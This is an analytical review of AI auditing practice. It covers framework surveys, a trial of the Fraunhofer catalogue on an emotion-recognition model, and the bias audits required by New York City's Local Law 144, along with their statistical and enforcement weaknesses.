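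The average RCVS depends only on the number of categories, because the categories' shares always add up to 1. It is 1/4 for the two documents with four categories of concern and 1/3 for ALTAI, which has three. The AVPI mainly measures how concentrated the concerns are, so a document with a single trivial concern would score 1, the worst possible result. ALTAI's 28 concerns split into groups of 19, 5 and 4, and the squares of their shares add up to (19² + 5² + 4²) / 28² = 0.51, which matches the published score.

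The CSGP is the proportion of recorded problems that are high-risk, so a document with one serious concern and no others would score 100%. Madhavan and colleagues misinterpret it as the proportion of high-risk problems that a document fails to address. The figures are also inconsistent. The paper's breakdown by risk level gives about 63% for both NIST and the ICO toolkit and 61% for ALTAI, which is practically a tie, but elsewhere in the paper NIST's CSGP is 56.41%. One table also swaps the total numbers of concerns for NIST and ALTAI.

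Madhavan and colleagues also acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, that their expert panel was small, and that their method makes no allowance for concerns they missed. They assumed that an organisation would follow each document perfectly and in isolation, whereas most companies have other security controls. Their definition of a concern fits ALTAI especially badly because ALTAI consists of questions, which nobody can implement "as written". The researchers tested no AI systems, so the study cannot show whether organisations that use these documents suffer more security failures. The individual examples of vague wording are more useful than the scores because the documents' publishers could correct them.

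### A trial of the Fraunhofer catalogue

Autischer and colleagues tried the Fraunhofer catalogue on a close copy of the emotion-recognition model from RIOT, an art installation by Karen Palmer in which a film changes in response to viewers' facial expressions, captured by webcam. They built the copy because the original software was no longer maintained. They assessed it only for reliability and fairness, improved it and assessed it again.

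The first assessment found that the copy identified the right emotion out of four about 54% of the time, but its average confidence in its answers was only 27%, a problem that the original documentation had hidden. A model with no preference between the four emotions would have a confidence of 25%. The training data did not include people's race, gender or age, which were needed to assess fairness, so the researchers used another AI tool, FairFace, to estimate them from the photographs.

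The researchers then built a larger model and trained it on more varied images. Its accuracy was 68.19%, above a minimum of 60%, and its average confidence rose to 78.7%. Accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men. Among racial groups, it was highest for white people and lowest for African Americans, a gap of 7.85 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the model met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

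The trial is good evidence that people outside Fraunhofer can use the catalogue to find real faults. Working through the questions led the researchers to collect missing data and run tests they might otherwise have skipped. They note that the catalogue relies mainly on documentation, and that they discovered the low confidence only by testing the model themselves.

The evidence that the improved model deserved to pass is much weaker. The researchers did not explain why 60% accuracy is enough or why a gap of 7.85 points is acceptable. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was 45.61%, more than 20 points below the other age groups. The researchers could not find more training images of older people and argued that this group was not the installation's main audience. They acknowledged that the gap would have to be fixed for other uses, but still passed the model on fairness.

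The reliability result is also open to question. The researchers treated the rise in confidence as an improvement, but a reliable model's confidence should roughly match how often it is right. The original copy was underconfident, but the new one appears overconfident, since its average confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy.

This was a first-party assessment because the researchers assessed their own model, and they agree that an independent assessment would provide further validation. They lacked the time to assess the other four dimensions, some of which also carried medium risk. Passing all six would still not have shown that the model complied with the EU AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and cannot replace the conformity assessment that the Act requires.

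## What the surveys of 2022 to 2024 counted

By 2022 there were enough frameworks for researchers to start surveying the field. One survey sorted the frameworks' questions by topic, and others covered auditors, audit tools, government guidance or academic articles. Together the surveys show fairly well which topics the frameworks cover and how rarely auditors follow one from start to finish, but they contain almost no evidence on whether a framework helps an auditor find faults.

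### Fourteen frameworks and 595 questions

Sewandono made the most detailed count, in the same 2023 thesis that merged fourteen frameworks into one list. Sewandono searched Google Scholar and Scopus for terms such as "algorithm", "assurance" and "guidelines" and found about 2,000 documents. Only 46 were about auditing AI, and many of the rest were about accountants using AI in ordinary audits. Sewandono could obtain 40 of the 46, and nine of those contained a framework. References in the documents led to seven more frameworks, and Sewandono kept five of them.

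Six of the fourteen come from academics, six from auditing or regulatory bodies, and two from companies that develop AI. Nine appear in the sections above. The other five are short:

- The Access Depth Framework (2021, 18 questions) sets out what an auditor can examine at different levels of access to a system.
- SMR (2021, 18 questions) turns the ethical analysis of an algorithm into practical steps.
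- The ESG Protocol (2022, 22 questions) covers environmental, social and governance effects.
- SLADA (2022, 7 questions) looks for risks mainly by asking whether people can explain the system's behaviour.
- A set of recommendations that Sewandono credits to OpenAI (2020, 9 questions) concerns ways to verify developers' claims about their systems.

Sewandono broke each framework into questions, including frameworks that consist of outcomes or steps, such as NIST's. Sewandono developed 23 labels while reading the resulting 595 questions, and gave each question one or more. The table shows the most common labels, the rarest ones and some in between. The percentages are averages across the frameworks in each group, and the last column is a count from the same data.

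| Label | Academic (6 frameworks) | Auditing and regulatory (6) | Industry (2) | Frameworks with any such question (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management of system | 33% | 32% | 22% | 13 |
| Documentation | 25% | 18% | 15% | 12 |
| Quality | 17% | 21% | 12% | 13 |
| Risk assessment | 16% | 14% | 11% | 12 |
| Stakeholders | 13% | 16% | 11% | 11 |
| Fairness | 7% | 8% | 14% | 12 |
| Human involvement | 5% | 13% | 10% | 11 |
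| Explainability | 8% | 5% | 2% | 10 |
| Privacy | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10 |
| Safety | 2% | 3% | 6% | 7 |
| Indirect environmental impact | 4% | 1% | 0% | 5 |
| Direct environmental impact | 2% | 1% | 0% | 4 |
| Autonomy | 0% | 1% | 0% | 3 |

About a third of the 595 questions concern how an organisation manages its system, and more than a fifth concern documentation. Sewandono considers this natural, because audits exist to make sure somebody governs the technology properly.

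At most 13 of the 595 questions mention the environment, and at least five of those come from the ESG Protocol, which was written to cover the subject. Nine of the fourteen frameworks have no environmental questions.

Autonomy is even rarer, with eight questions in three frameworks, but this figure is less reliable. The label covers both people's freedom to make their own decisions and a system's ability to act without them. Sewandono also left it off some obvious cases, such as two ALTAI questions about effects on "human autonomy", which are filed under risk assessment and other labels. Many questions about human control of AI are under "human involvement", a fairly common label.

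The largest label, "management of system", has the opposite problem because it covers questions on many subjects. It is the only label on ALTAI's question about whether the organisation has taken measures to keep the system from harming democracy. Another reader might have labelled the questions differently, and Sewandono describes no check by a second person. The totals also differ slightly between the thesis's analysis and its appendix, with 135 and 131 questions for ALTAI and 79 and 82 for the Netherlands Court of Audit's framework. These differences are too small to affect the main result.

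### Three questions out of seven

The percentages are easy to misread because the frameworks differ so much in length. Three of SLADA's 7 questions (43%) are about explainability, compared with four of ALTAI's 135 (3%), so SLADA's higher percentage does not mean that it covers the subject more thoroughly.

ALTAI's questions are also more specific. Separate questions cover whether the developer can trace which data led to a decision, whether the developer can trace which model or rules led to it, and whether users get an explanation. The fourth is about explaining trade-offs between ethical principles. By contrast, one of SLADA's three questions covers whether the algorithm is accurate, robust, interpretable and explainable. NOREA's framework has the most questions on explainability, with seven, but they make up only 6% of its list.

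Averaging the percentages makes the problem worse, since SLADA's seven questions then carry as much weight as capAI's 40. Explainability accounts for just over 4% of the questions both in academic frameworks (5 of 115) and in those from auditors and regulators (20 of 448). The table's averages are 8% for the academic frameworks and 5% for the others, and the whole difference comes from SLADA.

The industry figures are weaker still. Sewandono finds that the two industry frameworks lean towards fairness, privacy and safety, possibly because developers want the public's trust, but warns that two short frameworks can skew the figures. The 6% for safety represents a single question, while ALTAI alone has ten.

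Percentages help an auditor see what a framework emphasises, but counting its questions and then reading them is a better way to find out how much it covers.

Sewandono's merged list is also uneven. Of its 245 entries, 80 concern technical robustness and safety and only 13 concern society and the environment. Sewandono suggests this is because technical subjects lend themselves to concrete questions and many of the original frameworks took a technical perspective. Four of the merged questions draw on at least six frameworks each: whether the system performs at the level defined as acceptable, whether it presents its output clearly to everyone concerned, whether someone has carried out and documented a risk assessment, and whether someone has assessed how severe the risks are.

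The fourteen frameworks are a sample of early ones in English. Sewandono left out documents that were in other languages, behind a paywall or from before 2018, and searched only titles in Google Scholar. The search took place early in 2023 and found just one framework from that year.

### What auditors do in practice

*Who Audits the Auditors?* identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits or was relevant to them. The study included ten interviews and a survey sent to contacts at all 189 organisations, which received 152 replies. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit. Most of the others were researchers or campaigners, so neither 438 nor 152 is a count of auditors.

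Only 7% of the auditors said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. Between 43 and 46 auditors answered most of the detailed questions, so 7% is probably about three people. Most of the others had built their own methods, often for a particular kind of system. In another small sample, the accountants whom Sewandono interviewed in the Netherlands also picked questions from several frameworks.

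The survey also asked which parts of a system auditors examine. The most common answers, at 78% each, were the quality of the training data and the system's accuracy and fairness on sample data. Only 52% examined the company's engineering process, and 52% checked whether people could report harm or appeal a decision. This is almost the reverse of Sewandono's result, in which management and documentation came first. The respondents may have been more technical than the accountants and regulators who wrote the longest frameworks. Still, someone who judged AI auditing by its frameworks alone would probably underestimate how much testing auditors do.

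The auditors' main complaints were about what happens after an audit:

- 65% (28 of 43) lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time.
- 53% had no power to require changes before the system's launch.
- 80% had recommended changes that the organisation did not make.

No first-party auditor in the survey reported lacking access to data or technical details, but 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors (as AI researchers use these terms) did. The survey reached only 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors, so these percentages describe very small groups.

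Outsiders can check little of this. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied documentation and four supplied results. Some said confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing these. Many auditors said they tested for bias against people with a combination of characteristics, such as older women, but the researchers had too few examples to verify this.

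Respondents ranked compulsory audits first among 13 options for regulation and put accreditation of auditors and certification of systems in the bottom three. The researchers still recommended a formal way to evaluate auditors, possibly including accreditation. Respondents split almost evenly on whether the law should define an audit (47%) or only provide standards and guidelines (53%). Of the 152 respondents, 90 were in the United States and only one each in Africa, Asia and South America, so the ranking mainly reflects American opinion.

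### 390 tools, few of them for the end of an audit

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, looked at the tools available to auditors. They defined a tool very broadly, to include software, services, frameworks and anything else used in an audit. They began with 148 tools in August 2022, added 181 through targeted searches by October and another 61 by September 2023, for a total of 390. They sorted these into seven stages of an audit:

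| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and possible harms to investigate | 43 |
| Standards | Choose principles and criteria, and document systems | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Examine models and data with the developer's permission | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence about a system independently | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a system's behaviour | 116 |
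| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Press for changes after an audit | 13 |

The numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. Some figures are slightly higher elsewhere in the paper, such as 194 for standards and 126 for performance analysis, but the pattern is the same. Tools for setting standards, collecting data and measuring performance are about six times as common as those for finding harms, reporting results and pressing for change.

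The standards category overlaps most with the frameworks in Sewandono's thesis. It includes 75 statements of principles and 41 checklists or similar self-assessments, but only six methods for setting standards with the people an AI system affects.

Ojewale and colleagues also interviewed 35 people who audit AI or build audit tools, including journalists, academics, government staff and employees of technology companies. Many interviewees wanted better standards, despite the 184 standards tools. Some found the existing standards too vague to use, while others found them too focused on fairness and wanted guidance on subjects such as privacy. One participant at a large technology company suggested that regulators sort their guidance into three levels: a legal minimum, technically feasible ways to meet it, and best practices for the most ambitious companies.

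A lack of good data was among the most frequent complaints. Companies can decide who gets access to their systems and what those people see, so some auditors collect data themselves, which can be risky. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by volunteers. Auditors in the United States also worried that collecting data against a website's terms of service could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One government auditor said that even after getting the data, 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant. The survey found no tools for managing or processing audit data.

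The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks and referrals. Of the 27 interviews, 22 were in North America and five in Europe. The tool searches were mainly in English and could find only publicly mentioned tools. Ojewale and colleagues accept that they probably missed tools from other parts of the world. They also mistakenly describe the earlier field scan as a survey of 152 audit practitioners, when only 56 of those people had worked on an audit.

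### Government guidance

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, covered more of the world but fewer kinds of publisher. It reviewed "AI governance tools" (tools for mapping, measuring or managing AI systems and their risks) from governments and international organisations. Examples include Chile's process for buying AI for public services, scoring systems from Canada and Dubai, testing software from Singapore, and NIST's framework.

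The surveys classify the tools by what they contain: practical guidance, self-assessment questions, steps to follow, technical methods, software, or a score. These categories roughly match the distinction between question lists and process models, but they don't show whether anyone could certify a company against a tool.

Kaye and Dixon are mainly concerned that nobody routinely checks the tools. They warn that a poor tool can create a "false sense of confidence", and found that some tools recommended measurement methods for purposes the methods did not suit. Scores are especially risky because they look simple but may be wrong or need careful interpretation. Kaye and Dixon want publishers to document, review and audit their tools, and to prevent conflicts of interest.

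SHAP is a popular method for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output. Ojewale and colleagues cite researchers who consider its results easy to misuse, and note that official guidance often suggests such methods anyway. An auditor who follows that guidance could still give a loan applicant a misleading explanation.

### Whether a system can be audited at all

Some reviews looked at what must be in place before an audit can work. *Making It Possible for the Auditing of AI* (Li and Goel, 2024) reviewed research on both AI audits and auditability. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), which draws on that work, defines auditability as the capacity of a system and the processes behind it to be independently evaluated against set standards. This depends on conditions such as documentation, traceable data and access to logs. For example, if the maker of a CV-screening tool did not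 keep the version in use in March, no framework will help an auditor find out why the tool rejected someone that month.

Developers therefore have to build in auditability early. In *Operationalizing AI Auditability Measures* (2024), a follow-up case study, Li and Goel argue that developers must take measures at various stages of a system's life. Auditability thus depends partly on the company being audited, whereas Sewandono's labels describe only the questions an auditor asks.

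In 2022, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki examined continuous auditing, meaning automated checks that run in nearly real time while a system is in use. They found few existing tools and frameworks directly suitable for it. Sewandono's data fit this finding, since only seven of the fourteen frameworks have any question about periodic assessment, let alone continuous checks.

Automated monitoring can also miss bias, because a dashboard can compare results only for groups that its users know to look for. Sewandono gives the example of DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, which used an algorithm to select students for fraud investigations. The algorithm did not use ethnicity, but it was biased against students from minorities because it used facts closely linked to ethnicity, such as whether a student lived with relatives other than their parents. A monitoring dashboard could have run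 every day without revealing this bias.

### Why the numbers differ and where they agree

The surveys cannot be added together, because each has a different unit:

| Survey | Unit | Size | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewandono | Questions in frameworks | 595 questions, 14 frameworks | Frameworks in other languages or after early 2023 |
| *Who Audits the Auditors?* | People working on or around audits | 152 replies, 56 from auditors | Auditors outside the US and Europe |
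| Kaye and Dixon | Governance tools | Six types, from every inhabited continent | Tools from private companies |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Audit tools | 390 tools, 35 interviewees | Tools that are private or not in English |

Sewandono, for example, counts NIST's framework as 72 questions, while Kaye and Dixon count it as one governance tool. It would matter in the survey of auditors only if somebody used it. Under SMACTR, a model card is one of many documents that an auditor collects, but Ojewale and colleagues count it as a separate tool. The claims that the field has "hundreds of tools" and that it has about a dozen frameworks can therefore both be true.

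Literature reviews count documents. The International Panel on the Information Environment's *Global Approaches to Auditing Artificial Intelligence* covers 78 articles, 21 documents from industry associations and standards bodies, and policies from 20 countries. *Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024) reviews how the literature on AI audits defines ethical principles. Such reviews show what people propose, but they count an article that nobody has acted on the same as one that changed a company's practice.

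The surveys agree that guidance is plentiful but auditors share few methods, that external auditors often lack data, and that the people AI affects rarely have much of a role in audits. The International Panel also concluded that external auditors need better access. In the survey of auditors, 19 of 46 called it critical to involve the people most at risk, but only two provided documents showing that they had done so.

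This agreement is slightly weaker evidence because the studies are not fully independent. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who led the work on SMACTR, also co-wrote the survey of auditors and the survey of tools.

### Whether frameworks find more faults

None of these surveys tested whether an auditor who follows a framework finds more faults than one who does not. Sewandono's trial on Amsterdam's crowd-monitoring system could not show this either, because it ended after producing a list of questions. The city had asked for some control over which findings were published, so Sewandono proceeded without its cooperation and never collected evidence.

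The trial revealed a possible weakness in letting the public choose audit topics. Five of the twenty people interviewed gave answers that contradicted their own rankings. Fairness also ranked among the top three topics, although Sewandono thought the system's design made bias unlikely. An audit based on these preferences might spend much of its time on a minor risk.

*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that audits broadly follow the stages of a financial audit but that auditors tend not to measure their success. In the other surveys, the figure closest to a measure of success is the 80% of auditors who had seen an organisation leave a recommendation unimplemented, but it reflects the organisations' behaviour more than the quality of the audits.

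Researchers could test a framework directly by planting twenty faults in a CV-screening tool, such as mislabelled training data or a lower score for applicants with a gap in employment. They could then randomly assign some audit teams to use the framework and let the others use their own methods. They would record how many faults each team found, how many false alarms it raised and how many hours it spent. The faults need to be planted because nobody knows how many an ordinary system contains. But researchers can plant only the faults they think of, and a good framework might be most valuable for finding those that nobody expected.

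## Audits against fixed criteria, from New York's hiring law to assurance reports

A financial auditor gives an opinion on a limited question: whether a company's accounts follow the accounting rules. Some AI auditors want to work the same way, with criteria set in advance and a definite result. In 2023, New York City began requiring hiring tools to undergo audits based on one fixed measurement. The published reports still vary considerably because the law leaves most other decisions to employers and auditors.

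### Opinions and levels of assurance

Accountants call this kind of work an assurance engagement. For subjects other than past financial statements, such as a company's carbon emissions or its controls over an AI system, they can use ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. ISAE 3000 has no requirements for AI, so the criteria have to come from elsewhere, and they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The tool is fair" is not a reliable criterion, because two competent auditors could examine the same tool and disagree.

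An engagement also has a level of assurance, either reasonable or limited. For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to state an opinion that the company met the criteria. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and reports only whether anything suggested that the company had not met them. Neither level is a guarantee. Proposals for auditing frontier AI companies define their own assurance levels.

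### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adapts this approach to AI. Khoa Lam and five colleagues, who all worked for the audit firm BABL AI, call their version a criterion audit. An independent outside auditor determines whether an AI system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The auditor breaks these requirements into criteria, which must be clear enough to judge from the evidence whether the company has met each one. The system complies only if the company has met them all.

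Lam and colleagues set four conditions for such an audit. The criteria must be public, the purpose must be to check compliance or provide assurance, the auditors must have standardised training and accreditation, and at least some of the results must be public. Standardised training and accreditation were mostly an aspiration in 2024, when auditors still learned largely on the job.

The auditor can test the system directly or check tests that the company has done. Direct testing offers better protection against rubber-stamping. Lam and colleagues nevertheless base their procedure on checking the company's tests, because this is more efficient and because auditors may find it hard to judge their own tests impartially. For a tool that screens CVs, the audit would have five steps:

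1. **Scoping.** The auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the tool works and whether the company has tested it for bias.
2. **Documents.** The company submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor asks for anything missing and forms a first opinion.
3. **Verification.** The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by watching the company's staff repeat the bias calculation.
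4. **Report.** The auditor publishes the result for each criterion, the overall outcome, a formal opinion and the level of assurance. The company may correct factual errors beforehand.
5. **Certification.** The system receives a certificate that records whether it passed.

This certificate is much weaker than one from an accredited certifier of management systems, because no accreditor has checked the auditor's work.

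The auditor must judge whether the evidence is sufficient, relevant and free of material misstatements, meaning errors serious enough to affect a reader's decision. The auditor must also watch for attempts to game the audit. This takes both subject expertise and training in audit procedure, so skill in data science alone is not enough.

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 main criteria for New York's law:

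| Section | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact (unequal results between groups) | 8 | The company discloses the results for every disadvantaged group |
| Governance | 3 | Someone in the company is accountable for the risk of unequal results |
| Risk assessment | 3 | The company has identified the relevant risks of bias |

The law requires only the calculations in the first section. Lam and colleagues added the other two because an auditor needs to know how the company chose what to measure. For example, a risk assessment could show that recruiters rarely look past the first page of candidates, and the auditor could then ask whether the bias test accounted for who appears on that page.

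Some of the criteria still depend heavily on judgement, such as the one that requires an "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks".

ForHumanity, a non-profit, also writes criteria for independent AI audits. It published a guide to New York's bias audits in 2021, has an audit manual, and offers courses for auditors. Shea Brown of BABL AI helped write both the guide and the criterion audit. Lam and colleagues reported in 2024 that criteria from independent standard-setters, including ForHumanity, had not yet been widely adopted in industry.

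### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", which use statistics or AI to help employers choose whom to hire or promote. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes three main duties for an employer that uses one:

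- An independent auditor must audit the tool for bias every year.
- The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- The employer must tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. According to *Pramana* (2026), a paper on verifying the claims of AI agents, the notice must come ten business days in advance.

The audit's main measurement is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 30% of men and 18% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

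For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates.

US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that generally treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio for women in the example is well below 0.8. But a ratio on either side of that threshold does not establish whether illegal discrimination occurred.

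### What the law leaves open

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.6, keep using the tool and comply with the law, although it may face a claim under other discrimination laws. The EU's rules for auditing large online platforms, by contrast, require an overall result of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

The city's rules bar auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the companies involved, but do not specify what training an auditor needs. Lam and colleagues warn that employers can therefore shop around for a lenient auditor, and that a firm with stricter standards may lose business. Their employer competes in this market, so they have a commercial interest in tighter rules as well as first-hand experience of the problem.

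*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Getting access is often difficult because the law regulates employers, while outside vendors own most of the tools.

The prescribed measurement does not cover age or disability, and auditors may leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that the median test for scoring tools can also miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those 20 people, no woman gets an interview.

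Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers could use the same software, and only one would need an audit.

### How many employers published audits

Researchers have found few published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

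The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. They may not have used a covered tool, or they may have sent the notice only to people who applied. Some may have hidden the report so well that trained searchers missed it. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell how many of the others the law covers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York.

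A year later, Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported a similar pattern. Around 25 companies had published audits, and some employers had stopped using the tools.

The published results may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, but auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of it. Some auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This may make financial sense, because the fine for one continuing violation, at $1,500 a day, is at most $547,500 a year, while a low published ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

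### What the audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found contained 116 audits, each for a particular tool and type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study counted individual ratios, so the two findings could both be right. An audit may contain a dozen or more ratios, so many audits can include a low one even if only a small share of all ratios are low. Gerchick and colleagues also had another year of reports to examine.

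A larger problem was missing information. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and auditors left these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. The group's true selection rate would then lie between these limits:

selected / (known + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (known + unknown)

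Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.8. Another 25 applicants did not state their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 40/125, or 32%, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If all 25 were women and the tool advanced them, the rate would be 65/125, or 52%, and the ratio would rise to 1.04.

With this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Even 28% makes a ratio just above 0.8 hard to trust.

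Auditors also used very different data. The rules let them combine results from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's audit may contain little or none of that employer's data. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applications, and some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, which usually gives men and women similar results regardless of how the hiring tool would score them.

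Auditors did not calculate the impact ratio consistently. The ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Companies still drew confident conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that biases did not influence its screening features, although the public summary did not give the number of applicants in each group. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive of all audits, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old reports. An auditing firm raised some of the same concerns when it wrote software to automate the law's tests. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data requirements, data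 reliability and the range of groups covered among the problems.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. This is weak enforcement because a rejected candidate may never learn that a tool was involved. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their 2025 study.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

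The department had written a workbook for these checks but did not use it or consult the city's technology office. Its own reviewers therefore missed problems that other public auditors could find. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

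The department has since gained more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, will enforce the city's rules more aggressively. It advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools.

Stricter enforcement would produce more audits but would not show whether the law reduces discrimination. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot determine this because they do not know which employers use the tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a city study of how algorithmic and employment decision tools affect employees.

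### A prototype for broader assurance

New York's audits say almost nothing about how a company built its tool or whether it needed one. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a procedure that covers both. They released it in January 2026 as a prototype with five design requirements. It should:

- examine both the development process and its results;
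- cover every stage of a system's life and everyone involved, including the people it affects;
- give assessors clear instructions;
- recommend specific improvements;
- have evidence that it is usable and effective.

The assessor first finds out who fills each of six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects. A responsibility chart shows which stages each person should know about, and an interview guide lists the questions to ask. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.

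Next, the assessor rates the work at each stage as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading", with separate ratings for process and outcome. One topic is whether the system fits the organisation's existing work. A team that never considered how staff do the job today would be rated "lagging" on process. The team can follow the description of the next level to improve its rating.

The final report gives the whole system one of four grades:

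1. The assessor did not have enough access to judge it.
2. It does not meet the industry's basic expectations.
3. It meets the basic expectations, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. It follows best practice.

The first grade resembles a financial auditor's "disclaimer of opinion", in which the auditor explains why they cannot give one. The grade prevents a company from getting a better result by withholding evidence.

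Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two real systems and found a problem with each that an impact ratio would not have revealed. One system had tagged business documents at a large private company, which had already shut it down. In interviews with four employees, the researchers learned that managers had pushed for the project to show that the company was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. The other was a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. One of the seven people interviewed there, an intended user, said there was no way to get concrete information about the system's effects.

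The researchers also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions. Most found the procedure comprehensive and easy to learn. One liked that it could create "a mutual understanding of what good looks like". But one found it too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three expected errors from differences in assessors' skills and judgement, or from gaps in the information available. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment.

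Interviewees in the trials also had difficulties. One user of the housing system struggled with questions far from their own work and doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all.

These are early tests, and the researchers applied the procedure themselves while still revising it. They did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so the trials barely tested the half of the method that concerns outcomes. The experts judged a presentation rather than carrying out an assessment. Kim and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for long-term comparisons with teams that use other methods. Their funders included the accountancy firm PwC.

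They also use "third party" more loosely than ISO does, to mean anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. This could include a colleague from another department.

### Narrow criteria and open-ended audits

Critics of New York's approach argue that narrow criteria miss serious harms. A tool could reject most disabled applicants and still have perfect impact ratios for sex and race. If the audit report then describes the tool as unbiased, the audit may do harm by discouraging further questions. Experience with Local Law 144 supports this objection. It also suggests that the law's criteria would be unlikely to meet ISAE 3000's completeness requirement if an auditor used them to support a general claim of fairness.

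Defenders of fixed criteria reply that nobody can compare the results of open-ended audits. If one auditor checks a tool for age bias and another checks a competing tool for security flaws, a buyer cannot tell which tool is better. Kim and colleagues accept that one-off audits may find much the same problems as their own procedure, but argue that only a standard procedure creates consistent expectations and allows comparison between systems. Lam and colleagues add that a precise scope lets people measure the quality of the audits themselves.

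New York's audits weaken this reply because they were hard to compare even though they used a fixed measurement. For a fair comparison, the criteria would also have to specify where the data comes from, which group is used for comparison and how missing information is handled. Kim and colleagues use broader ratings, which leave more to the assessor's judgement, and have not reported whether two assessors would give the same system the same grade.

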